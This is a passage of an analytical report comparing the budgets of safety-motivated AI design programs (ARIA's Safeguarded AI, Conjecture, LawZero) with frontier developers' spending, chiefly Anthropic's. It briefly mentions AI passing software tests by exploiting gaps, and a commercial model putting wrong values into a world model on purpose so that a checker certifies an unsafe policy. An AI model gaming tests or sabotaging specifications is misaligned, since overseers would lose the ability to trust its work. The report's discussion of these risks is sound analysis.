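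The new plan starts from the problem that AI can already write large programs faster than people can review them. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, work that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA's toolkit is intended to let many AI agents write programs and proofs of their correctness in parallel. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database, and the database could reject any entry whose proof failed the checker. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, because a program can be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong.

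Cancelling the award left the tooling plan without the machine learning organisation that was supposed to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in August or September 2027. Ammann now lists the toolkit's maintenance and governance after the programme ends among her open questions.

ARIA also dropped the second phase of industrial applications and made cybersecurity the priority, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page from mid-2026. This choice has a good precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which used formally verified software on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. Formally verifying software has usually become much harder as the software grows, and ARIA hopes that AI can reduce the work involved.

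The cybersecurity call opened in May 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six "blue teams", which build and verify security software, and £2 million to £3 million for one "red team", which attacks it. The total could therefore range from £9.5 million to £24 million, and a total of about £20 million would require five or six blue teams.

A total of £20 million would be hard to fit within the original budget. The earlier calls that went ahead and the money moved to tooling come to £45.5 million (£27.5 million and £18 million respectively). That leaves £13.5 million for cybersecurity, or less if theory continued to receive money after its first year. ARIA would have to choose fewer teams, underspend elsewhere or increase the budget. After the first call closed in July 2026, ARIA began accepting applications on a rolling basis, with quarterly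 reviews. It expects to fund a small number of projects this way. It promised to announce the first call's successful teams "in the coming months".

In total, ARIA cancelled or redirected £26.4 million, about 45 per cent of the programme's planned spending. The remaining work is mainly a set of tools for checking what other people's AI produces. The original design counts as a safety-motivated architecture program, but the comparison with frontier developers should not treat £59 million, or even £18 million, as money that went into building a different AI.

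### Why the award ended

Compared with frontier AI budgets, £18 million might seem too little. If the recipient had spent half of it on chips at $2 an hour, it could have run about 340 chips continuously for two years. That is roughly 6 million chip-hours, about half of what the 10²⁵-operation training run in the earlier example needs. The other half would have had to pay for security and a new institution, with help from the recipient's outside funders.

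But the recipient did not need to pretrain a frontier model, and 340 chips are enough for substantial fine-tuning and experimentation. A larger grant would not have resolved Dalrymple's objection either, because frontier developers would still have been about to produce many of the same capabilities. The award's size mattered indirectly, because a team with about £11 million a year was unlikely to stay ahead of those companies in areas they were also keen to improve, such as AI for mathematics and programming.

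Dalrymple's own explanation is more convincing, and the design strengthens it. The checker accepts a correct certificate from any source. If a commercial model finds the function V for the reservoir, its motives don't affect whether V is valid, and having a specially built model find V would add no safety. ARIA can therefore wait for better commercial models and use them. Dalrymple also expects frontier developers to train their models with ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker makes a good scoring procedure for reinforcement learning. A proof has to cover every case, whereas an AI can sometimes pass software tests by exploiting gaps in them.

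This argument is strongest for finding proofs. A commercial model that helps to write the world model could put 0.2 where 0.4 belongs, by accident or on purpose, and the checker would then approve a certificate for an unsafe policy. People have to catch such errors. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI depend on how reliable and aligned the models are, and she leaves open whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Developers also have less commercial reason to train policies that are easy to verify than to train models that program better. Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities to arrive by default, so he did not claim that dedicated model-building was unnecessary at any price.

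The goal also changed. ARIA now says that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects only the deployments that go through it, so a certified controller may still help the company that runs a power grid, but it can't stop someone else from using an openly available model to attack that grid. Secure software helps whether or not the attacker's AI is behind a gatekeeper.

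This better explains why ARIA did not revive the award than why it cancelled it in the first place. In November 2025 ARIA still said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. The goal had begun to shift, since Dalrymple was already proposing a formally verified firewall as the next demonstration. He did so partly because he expected AI to change society sooner and wanted faster results. But the reason he gave for stopping the selection was that frontier models would soon do much of the work. The retreat from a gatekeeper consensus came later, in the 2026 thesis.

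LawZero can't use the same argument to save money, because no small program could check Scientist AI's forecasts. ARIA's decision is good evidence against paying for a special model whose output a simple program can verify, but much weaker evidence against paying for one whose output people would have to take on trust.

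## Cognitive emulation and other small programs

Conjecture wanted people to be able to follow the model's reasoning, whereas Safeguarded AI could tolerate an opaque model because a small program would check its proofs. Conjecture has had far less to spend than ARIA or LawZero. Its income in 2022 was roughly $10 million by one outside estimate, mostly from investors, and its planning grant from ARIA in 2025 probably added a few hundred thousand pounds at most.

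### Reasoning in steps that people can follow

Conjecture's original proposal, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), defines "Magic" as any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Developers give large models new abilities by adding Magic, training a bigger network with more computing power and finding out afterwards what it can do. Conjecture instead wanted to reproduce human reasoning step by step, with as little Magic as possible and a clear record of where it remained. The company compared this to the programming language Rust, which requires programmers to label any code that gives up the usual protections against memory errors.

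"Emulation" here refers to reasoning, not brains. A step can be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it does what a person's reasoning would do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

A second document, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), turned this into design rules. Developers would train small models for specific, predictable tasks, connect them with ordinary software, and keep a person in the loop. The rules exclude autonomous agents and single networks trained to handle everything from the first input to the final action.

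Suppose a firm wants to find unfair payment terms in its supplier contracts. Ordinary software splits each contract into clauses, and a small language model, the only step that is Magic, picks out the ones about payment. More ordinary software then extracts the dates and interest rates, and a fixed rule compares them with the firm's policy. If the answer is wrong, the user can inspect each step to see whether the model missed a clause or the rule was badly written.

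Splitting a task up also creates more places for it to go wrong. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, then

P(whole task correct) = pⁿ

If each step is 98 per cent reliable, a twenty-step task gives a correct result only 67 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches and repairs nine errors in ten raises the reliability of each step to 99.8 per cent and of the whole task to about 96 per cent. But the reviewer has to read all twenty steps, so the money a design saves on computing can end up paying for reviewers.

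Conjecture wanted to keep the systems' abilities within a roughly human range because society already has long experience of managing people through laws, companies and other institutions. Its test of a developer's success was whether cognitive emulations could replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. Such systems could speed up research on making more powerful AI safe. Conjecture did not claim to have solved misuse, and it warned that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a catastrophe.

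### Can it compete?

Conjecture admitted that this would be a slower route to general AI, and its chess example is not encouraging. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a lot of custom human work. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was simpler in some ways and far stronger. If cognitive emulation resembles Deep Blue, its developers can skip the frontier training run but must pay engineers to break down tasks one by one. Neither of Conjecture's 2023 documents reports an experiment measuring how much capability this approach yields for the money.

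Readers of the forum LessWrong raised the same problem in replies to *Cognitive Emulation*. One asked how a less capable system would win users, and whether the plan relied on lawmakers banning end-to-end systems. Another thought the proposal looked like the AI that researchers had tried to build before deep learning, and that those researchers had made little progress until they accepted Magic.

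This history is a good reason to doubt that people can write out general reasoning by hand. It is weaker evidence against the July 2023 design, since small neural networks can now handle tasks the older programs failed at, such as reading untidy text. But each task given to a network increases the share of the system's ability that nobody can inspect. Conjecture would have to show that a useful system can be mostly transparent, and counting its components can't establish that. The length of the system's reasoning also matters, since a person can check a chain of twenty steps but perhaps not one of twenty thousand.

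Another difficulty is that a system that reasons no better than a person could still run very fast and in many copies. A thousand copies working around the clock are not much like a human employee. Conjecture's rule against swarms of agents addresses this in principle, but it also limits output to what human supervisors have time to review. That would be a serious commercial disadvantage against companies without that limit.

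Conjecture withheld most technical details because it believed that other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Withholding them makes sense if the method could help those developers, but it left outsiders with little to assess. One LessWrong reader wrote that the post "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Another praised the approach for being different from others and not obviously bad. That is a reasonable case for spending a few million dollars to find out more, but not for a frontier-scale budget.

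Conjecture complained that users can't see how GPT-4 reached an answer. That complaint is less striking than it was, because models that write out their reasoning before answering have become standard since 2023. But the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, whereas in Conjecture's design the visible steps are supposed to be the computation.

### Investors, products and the register

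Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a group that built open language models. The April 2022 launch notice, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, names seven investors without saying how much each put in:

- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub
- Daniel Gross, a start-up investor
- Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe
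- Arthur Breitman, a cryptocurrency founder
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher
- Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November

The estimate of $10 million for 2022 is the best available total, but it dates from 2023 and would miss any later investment.

Venture investors profit only if the company becomes valuable enough for someone to buy their shares. They may pay for research for a few years, but the next round usually depends on having customers, or at least a believable plan to get them. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including computing, $10 million would support twenty people for two years. Conjecture would have had to find revenue or new backers well before it could finish redesigning AI.

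One of Conjecture's early products was Verbalize, an automatic transcription service. Transcription does not require bounded, human-like reasoning, so Verbalize looks much more like a way to earn money than a test of the theory. The company's public case for its research also became more commercial. The February 2023 proposal is about surviving the arrival of dangerous AI. Five months later the company was promising systems that would fit into business workflows "with ease", though most of its argument was still about safety. By December 2024 it was calling its approach "Cognitive Software".

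Conjecture probably chose some of its products to bring in revenue. The evidence that the need for revenue changed its research is weaker, because a tool that automates office work in readable steps is close to the kind of system cognitive emulation is meant to produce. A company can sell such a tool and learn from it. The risk is that customers will pay for reliability on their own tasks and care little whether the method would still be safe in a far more capable system.

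Conjecture's home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, still presented cognitive emulation as a new AI architecture in June 2026. However, leaving a home page online takes almost no effort, and the newest article listed beside the 2023 introduction is from December 2024. Conjecture has not publicly abandoned the idea, but there is little evidence of how much work continues.

Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of the British company register from about January 2026, shows that the company had filed accounts for 2024 and had to file the next set by the end of September 2026. Leahy was the only director. The accounts are of a type open to small companies that don't need an audit. For 2024, that generally meant meeting two of three limits: 50 employees, £10.2 million of turnover and £5.1 million of assets. Conjecture was therefore probably still small, but the summary, the launch notice and the two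 2023 documents don't give staff numbers.

Endole also reports just one shareholder. Venture investors would normally appear as shareholders, so Conjecture's backers may have invested through another company or through agreements that turn into shares later. Either way, the list of shareholders doesn't show how much the company has raised.

### The planning grant

Conjecture's grant from ARIA was for planning an organisation and a research programme, not for building a cognitive emulation. The planning call from Dalrymple's programme offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, and ARIA later said it had funded "a handful". The calls do not list the amount for each team, but five equal grants would have been £200,000 each, or about $270,000.

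That would come to £29,000 to £57,000 per person per month for one or two people over three and a half months, which is generous. Either the grants were smaller or much of the money went on other costs. ARIA let teams charge for legal and accountancy advice on setting up the new non-profit, which it would not normally have paid for.

The full award of £18 million, about $24 million, would have been more than twice what Conjecture raised in 2022. But the money would have gone to a separate non-profit, and Dalrymple's team asked applicants how they would prevent inventions from leaving it through, for example, an exclusive licence to another organisation. So Conjecture's investors could not have counted on owning the most valuable results.

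Applicants also had to predict on the form how far their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. That progress later led ARIA to stop the competition, by which time the planning teams must have done most of their work. ARIA did not name any of these teams in its explanation, so it is unclear whether Conjecture intended to bid for the full award. The planning grant did not lead to a larger one from ARIA.

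### Other candidates for the comparison

Several smaller efforts resemble these programs, but each of the closest matches lacks a distinct AI design, a clear safety motive or a separately published funding figure.

Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, led by Vanessa Kosoy at the non-profit ALTER, is one of the 22 theory projects listed under Dalrymple's programme. Kosoy is trying to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that researchers could use to prove that a suitably designed AI will pursue its user's goals. The project fits this report's subject in both motive and ambition. The project list doesn't include amounts, so Kosoy's share may have been above or below the average ceiling of about £160,000 for the first year. When Ammann took over as director, ARIA said that existing contracts and funding for this part of the programme would not change.

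The programme that Dalrymple started has now chosen eight cybersecurity projects, with published funding of £22 million in total, or an average of £2.75 million each. None of them involves a new AI design. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

These awards come to £8.5 million more than the £13.5 million that seemed to be left for cybersecurity. ARIA still gives the programme's total as £59 million, so some of the money earmarked for tooling or earlier projects has presumably moved again.

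Research on brain-like AI is harder to classify. One reply to *Cognitive Emulation* grouped Conjecture with Obelisk, an Astera Institute project funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. In the brain-like designs the reply describes, developers would build interconnected neural networks modelled loosely on the brain's circuits. They could then study the parts with neuroscience tools and change the system's behaviour by turning particular parts up or down.

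The writer supported this approach in 2022 but later feared that ordinary machine learning would produce dangerous AI first. The reply gives no funding figure for Obelisk, and one reader's grouping doesn't show that safety is the main reason for the project. Brain-like designs can also appeal to those who simply expect them to work better, including some labs that have raised a billion dollars or more.

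In the table, the three ARIA rows are parts of the £59 million programme and should not be added to it.

| Program | What the money was for | Amount | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation, Conjecture | Research and commercial products | Roughly $10 million in 2022, by an outside estimate; later investment unknown | Still on the company's home page in June 2026; newest listed article from December 2024 |
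| Conjecture's planning grant, ARIA | A proposal for the machine learning award | About £200,000 ($270,000) if five teams shared the budget equally; the calls give no individual amount | Planning stage over; ARIA cancelled the larger award in 2025 |
| Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, ALTER | Mathematical theory of learning agents | No individual amount in ARIA's project list; average ceiling of about £160,000 ($210,000) per theory project in the first year | Listed as a funded project |
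| Cybersecurity projects, ARIA | AI-written security proofs, not a new AI design | £22 million ($29 million) for eight projects | Teams selected |

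## What frontier developers spend, and how large the gap is

The three programs have about $350 million if every promise is counted at its maximum: $260 million for LawZero, $78 million for Safeguarded AI and $10 million for Conjecture. Anthropic spent about that much on computing in an average week of the first half of 2026.

Anthropic has the best-documented finances of the frontier developers because it had to disclose them before selling shares. Its prospectus of 26 October 2026 gives results through June, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published a week later, adds the third quarter. OpenAI has filed for its own listing only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware.

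### Anthropic's accounts

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports. A year earlier the half-year bill was $2.33 billion. These sums cover the chips, data centres and power for training models as well as for answering customers. Tom's Hardware separates the two uses by subtraction, in billions of dollars:

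8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = 5.93

The $2.38 billion is Anthropic's cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving paying customers. The $0.64 billion is an upper estimate of the cost of free access to Claude. Both deductions are upper limits, so at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent of the bill, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The bill had nearly quadrupled in a year. For the first half of 2025, the same method gives $1.20 billion, or about 52 per cent.

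R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent. If at least $5.93 billion of that was for compute, then at most $3.81 billion, or 39 per cent, went on staff and everything else. That share is within the 29 to 49 per cent that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gave for research staff on older models, so the split between staff and compute may not have changed much.

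Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's spending. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, the company kept 66% of its revenue, or about $10.7 billion, which was about $1 billion more than it spent on research. Other overheads left it with an operating loss of $693 million. LawZero has no such income and must find another donor or government to spend more.

Anthropic has relied on investors to fund its losses. Its total operating costs were about $0.6 billion in 2023, $3.4 billion in 2024 and $12.6 billion in 2025, calculated by adding the operating losses and revenue reported by Financial Express. The 2025 figure includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. In the first nine months of 2026, the total was $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile.

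The far larger losses in some headlines are mostly not spending. Of the $104 billion net loss for those nine months, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss.

### A third quarter at twice the price

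Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which leaves about $3.3 billion of the roughly $8.9 billion first-half total for the first quarter. CNN Chile reports $18.8 billion for the nine months to September, so the third quarter must have cost about $9.9 billion. The average daily cost therefore rose from $49 million in the first half to $107 million in the third quarter.

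Higher prices account for part of the increase. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, so it rented more at short notice (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). This short-term compute came to $5.0 billion in the quarter and cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic doesn't give the premium. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the quarter's compute would have cost $7.4 billion at long-contract prices, still about 30 per cent more than the whole second-quarter bill.

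It is harder to say how much of the new capacity went to research. Anthropic bought it to meet customer demand, but it runs all its machines as one pool, so a chip rented for customers can free another for experiments. The ratios below use research figures from the first half of 2026, which are probably somewhat low for the autumn.

### Why $895 billion is not a training budget

By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion. That is about 30,000 times LawZero's $30 million in launch donations, though the ratio means very little.

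The contracts cover capacity for serving customers as well as for research, and payments run until 2045. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That implies an average of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030.

Estimates of the total also vary by source. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion from the October prospectus. Tom's Hardware got roughly $782 billion to $807 billion from the same document by adding up the individual deals, including some that are only ceilings or estimates. A week later, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion.

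Anthropic has not raised the money either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes some deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion. Anthropic will pay the rent mainly from future sales, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth of those sales by one year could bankrupt it.

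Only the amount due soon under the contracts helps to predict research spending. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year on compute. The $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is nearly 80 per cent more, so compute spending will probably keep rising steeply unless revenue is lower than expected and Anthropic exits the contracts that allow it to.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

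OpenAI's costs are known only from secondhand sources. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts them at $34 billion, most likely for 2025, and says that close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier and one of its investors. The figure does not separate out research spending. If the payments to Microsoft, about $17 billion, were all for computing, and if OpenAI divided its computing as Anthropic did in 2025 and early 2026, then OpenAI spent $9 billion to $11 billion on research compute. Both assumptions are shaky, and OpenAI's total computing bill may have been larger because it also had other suppliers.

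Epoch AI reports $50 billion in computing spending for 2026, or $137 million a day, which is more than Anthropic spent per day even in its expensive third quarter. This figure, too, covers both research and serving.

Microsoft's dual role helps explain how the developers can raise such sums. A cloud company that invests in a developer can expect to get much of its money back as sales. Amazon, for example, has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing by 2036. The governments and foundations that fund LawZero get useful research but no revenue.

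Google and Meta train frontier models inside much larger businesses, so the nearest available measure of their spending is capital expenditure. It sets a very loose upper limit on the hardware either company could buy for research in a year, because Google's new data centres will also run its search engine and video service. Some of the capacity is also for Anthropic, whose commitment to Google's cloud had reached $121.3 billion by November, according to Rijo. The safest outer limit is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole industry, near $1 trillion a year. Meta's financing gives some idea of one company's contribution to that total. Hindustan Times reported that in the week Anthropic filed its prospectus, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion.

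### What a final training run costs now

The most often quoted training costs, such as those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, are out of date because OpenAI trained both models with the computing it had before 2025.

Anthropic's accounts show $5.93 billion of research compute for the first half of 2026. Applying Denain and Wu's proportions, a tenth to a quarter of research compute, gives roughly $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion for training all the models it finished in that time. A single run therefore probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest may have cost about a billion. However, the proportions come from other companies, and the $5.93 billion includes employees' everyday use of Claude, which makes the estimate too high by an unknown amount.

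The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* gives a much larger figure for Anthropic's 2025 training spending, $4.1 billion, which it attributes to leaked documents in the press. This can be checked against Anthropic's accounts. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), compute costs rose by $14.4 billion between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, so they must have been about $4.4 billion in the earlier period. If costs in the last quarter of 2025 were between those of the quarters on either side, the full-year total was between $6.4 billion and $7.7 billion. Training spending of $4.1 billion would be more than half of that, which is believable if "training" means nearly all research compute. It can't be the cost of one model, because on Denain and Wu's proportions, all the final training runs of 2025 together would have cost $0.4 billion to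 $1 billion.

### The gap, calculated several ways

LawZero's $30 million in launch money would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for about 15 hours at the first-half rate of $49 million a day, and the full C$300 million (about US$225 million) would have covered it for four and a half days. At the third-quarter rate, the launch money would have lasted less than seven hours and the full amount about two days. Conjecture's estimated $10 million for 2022 would have lasted five hours at the first-half rate.

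These comparisons set a budget for several years against spending that includes serving customers. The table compares yearly rates instead. Unless a row is marked otherwise, Anthropic's figures are its totals for the first half of 2026, doubled. Each of the last four columns gives the spending as a multiple of LawZero's yearly budget.

| Yearly spending | Amount | Launch money, $20 million a year | C$300 million over five years, $45 million a year | Over three years, $75 million a year | Over two years, $113 million a year |
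|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's final training runs, rough estimate | $1.2–3.0 billion | 60–150 | 26–66 | 16–40 | 11–26 |
| Anthropic's research compute, at least | $11.9 billion | 590 | 260 | 160 | 110 |
| All Anthropic's compute | $17.9 billion | 890 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Anthropic's research and development | $19.5 billion | 970 | 430 | 260 | 170 |
| All Anthropic's compute, third-quarter rate | $39 billion | 2,000 | 880 | 530 | 350 |
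| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | $50 billion | 2,500 | 1,100 | 670 | 440 |
| Anthropic's contract payments due by September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 3,500 | 1,600 | 930 | 620 |
| AI capital expenditure, whole industry | About $1 trillion | 50,000 | 22,000 | 13,000 | 8,900 |

The research and development row gives the fairest comparison. On that measure, Anthropic was spending nearly 1,000 times as much as LawZero could at launch. The Canadian and German funding reduces the ratio to 430 if spread over five years, 260 over three, and 170 over two. If LawZero spends half its money on computing, the numbers in the research compute row double.

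The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1,400 to 1 for the machine learning award that ARIA cancelled, worth about $14 million a year including the recipient's outside funding.

LawZero's gain looks smaller once we account for Anthropic's growth since mid-2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's research and development spending rose about fivefold in a year, which implies a rate of about $3.9 billion a year in the first half of 2025. That was some 200 times LawZero's yearly budget when it launched with $30 million. If LawZero spreads its new commitment of up to C$300 million over three years, its yearly budget will be almost four times what it was, but Anthropic's spending has grown more, so the ratio will rise to 260. This would leave LawZero slightly worse off relative to Anthropic than it was at launch, though it would be slightly better off if it spent the money over two years.

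The gap will probably widen while LawZero is spending its funding. If two-thirds of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay by September 2027 goes to research, Anthropic will spend about $46 billion a year on research compute. That is about 610 times a LawZero budget of $75 million, compared with 160 times in the table.

The gap was much smaller a few years ago. Anthropic's operating costs in 2023, about $0.6 billion, were roughly 60 times what Conjecture took in during 2022, but only eight times the $75 million a year that LawZero could have over three years. The gap has since widened, mostly because developers' spending has grown, even though safety programs have more money than they used to.

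The gap is similar when measured by total money raised instead of yearly spending. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September 2026, and it received about $79.4 billion more from its share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The total is about 850 times LawZero's $260 million, a figure that assumes governments pay everything they have promised.

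The gap per person is surprisingly small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, 350 times the 15 with whom LawZero started. Anthropic's research and development spending came to $3.7 million a year per employee, salespeople included, compared with $1.3 million for LawZero's launch budget. So a researcher at LawZero isn't badly equipped by industry standards, at least for work that one person or a small team can do. But a large training run needs thousands of chips at once, which an organisation of 15 people can't afford even with a decent budget per head.

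### Is it unfair to compare them?

Someone at LawZero or ARIA could reasonably object that all of these ratios compare laboratories testing an idea with companies building and selling a product. The programs aren't pretraining frontier models. Safeguarded AI would have fine-tuned an existing model, Conjecture wanted small models, and LawZero planned to start with open-weight models that someone else had paid for.

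Removing product costs does little to narrow the gap. The research rows already exclude the cost of serving customers. Subtracting the final training runs as well, at the high estimate of $3.0 billion a year, lowers Anthropic's research and development spending from $19.5 billion to $16.5 billion, and the launch-era ratio from 970 to about 830. Most of the gap is in spending on experiments, unreleased models and staff, which a program with a new design also needs.

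Still, the objection is right about the first stage of a program's work, which is to test whether a Predictor trained on relabelled data avoids the goals that ordinary models pick up. The cost of that test does not rise when Anthropic spends more. With half of the C$300 million, LawZero could rent enough chips for about five training runs of 10²⁵ operations, which should be ample for tests on small Predictors. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is therefore of almost no use to a funder at this stage, who needs to know whether $20 million or $75 million a year would pay for the planned experiments.

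Open-weight models also subsidize the programs, and none of the ratios include this. A program that downloads a model whose training cost $100 million has, in a sense, received a subsidy worth five times LawZero's yearly budget at launch. Conjecture or ARIA could have used such a model in a finished system, but LawZero can use one only for its early experiments.

The objection fails once a program claims that its system could replace or guard frontier models. If Bengio is right that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, even if only for the most capable agents, LawZero will eventually have to match the capabilities that frontier developers pay for. Those developers are then the right companies to compare it with, but their budgets still don't show how much LawZero would need, since a later entrant may need to spend much less than the leader.

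The comparison is also somewhat unfair in the other direction, since a dollar probably buys more computing capacity at Anthropic than at a small non-profit. Anthropic gets most of its capacity under long contracts, and its experience in the third quarter shows how much more it costs to rent at short notice. A non-profit that can't promise a supplier billions of dollars over ten years may have to pay closer to the short-notice price, unless it gets donated machines or a favourable deal like the one Hypertec and 5C might offer LawZero.

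Frontier developers also get help from their own AI models. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Rijo reports. LawZero's staff can get some of the same help by paying to use Claude or one of its competitors. But they can't use unreleased models, and they have to pay the customer's price, which in the first half of 2026 averaged nearly seven times what it cost Anthropic to serve its customers.

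### What developers spend on safety research

Comparing the programs with the developers' own safety research would be useful, since both claim the same purpose, but press accounts of Anthropic's filing give no separate figure for safety research. After the share sale, Amodei promised to keep investing in safety research, including alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but did not name a sum. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors.

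If Anthropic spent 0.1 per cent of its research and development money on safety research, that would be about $19 million a year, nearly as much as LawZero's entire launch budget. At 1 per cent, the figure would be $195 million, well above the $113 million a year that LawZero would have if it spent the C$300 million in two years. Anthropic presents safety as its reason for existing, so 1 per cent seems a low guess, and it probably spends more on safety research than all the safety-motivated architecture programs combined.

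Any published figure for a developer's safety spending would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could record the whole cost as either safety or product development. If a developer delays a release to run more tests, it may lose far more in sales than the tests cost, and that loss would not appear as research spending. Money spent on making standard models safer also does not fund a different design. If the diagnosis behind Scientist AI is correct, a developer could spend billions of dollars on making its existing models safer without removing the source of the problem.

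Anthropic's wealth may also reach outside programs through donations by its employees and founders. In the third quarter alone, the company recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which need not go to AI safety. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero at most $225 million, about a ninth of that amount. According to Mint, each of Anthropic's seven founders also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the November offering. At the final price of $83, each founder's shares would bring in about $280 million, which is also more than the two governments have promised LawZero. The founders have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 per cent of their shares.

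## Investor-backed laboratories pursuing other alternatives

Investors have put far more money into unproven ways of building AI than governments and donors have promised the safety programs. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have raised about $9 billion in total, roughly 26 times the maximum funding for LawZero, Safeguarded AI and Conjecture combined. The oldest of these investor-backed labs dates from 2024. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) counts SSI and Ineffable among the "neolabs", young companies that aim to build advanced AI and often have founders from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

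### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had also invested in Conjecture. As its name suggests, the company aims to build a safe AI that is far more capable than people. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, said in 2025 that SSI would release no products until it had built such an AI.

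SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion a few months later, when it raised $2 billion. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* puts the total raised by mid-2026 at more than $3 billion. Nvidia bought a large stake in July 2026 at a price the companies did not disclose. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) estimates Nvidia's share at about $5 billion and SSI's total at $7 billion. Adding $5 billion to the earlier $3 billion gives $8 billion, so the $7 billion used here could be off by a billion or more. The $32 billion valuation that still circulates is from April 2025 and doesn't indicate what Nvidia paid.

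SSI had about 20 employees in early 2025 and more than 50 by August 2026, so it has raised up to $140 million per person. It had been training on Google's own chips, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). The new deal gives it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest hardware. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects ten times as much computing within 12 months. According to Globes, Nvidia will probably get its money back through chip sales. Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic.

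Nobody outside SSI knows what its computing is for. Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb", and in July 2026 he described the research as focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) recounts a November 2025 interview in which he argued that adding data, parameters and computing was producing smaller improvements than before, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. These remarks identify a problem SSI wants to solve, but not how it would solve it.

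Globes describes speculation that SSI has a model that updates its parameters as it processes text. An ordinary model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can use a document during a conversation but doesn't learn from it permanently. Updating parameters during use is difficult because they also store everything else the model has learned, so an update that stores one document can damage older abilities or undo safety training.

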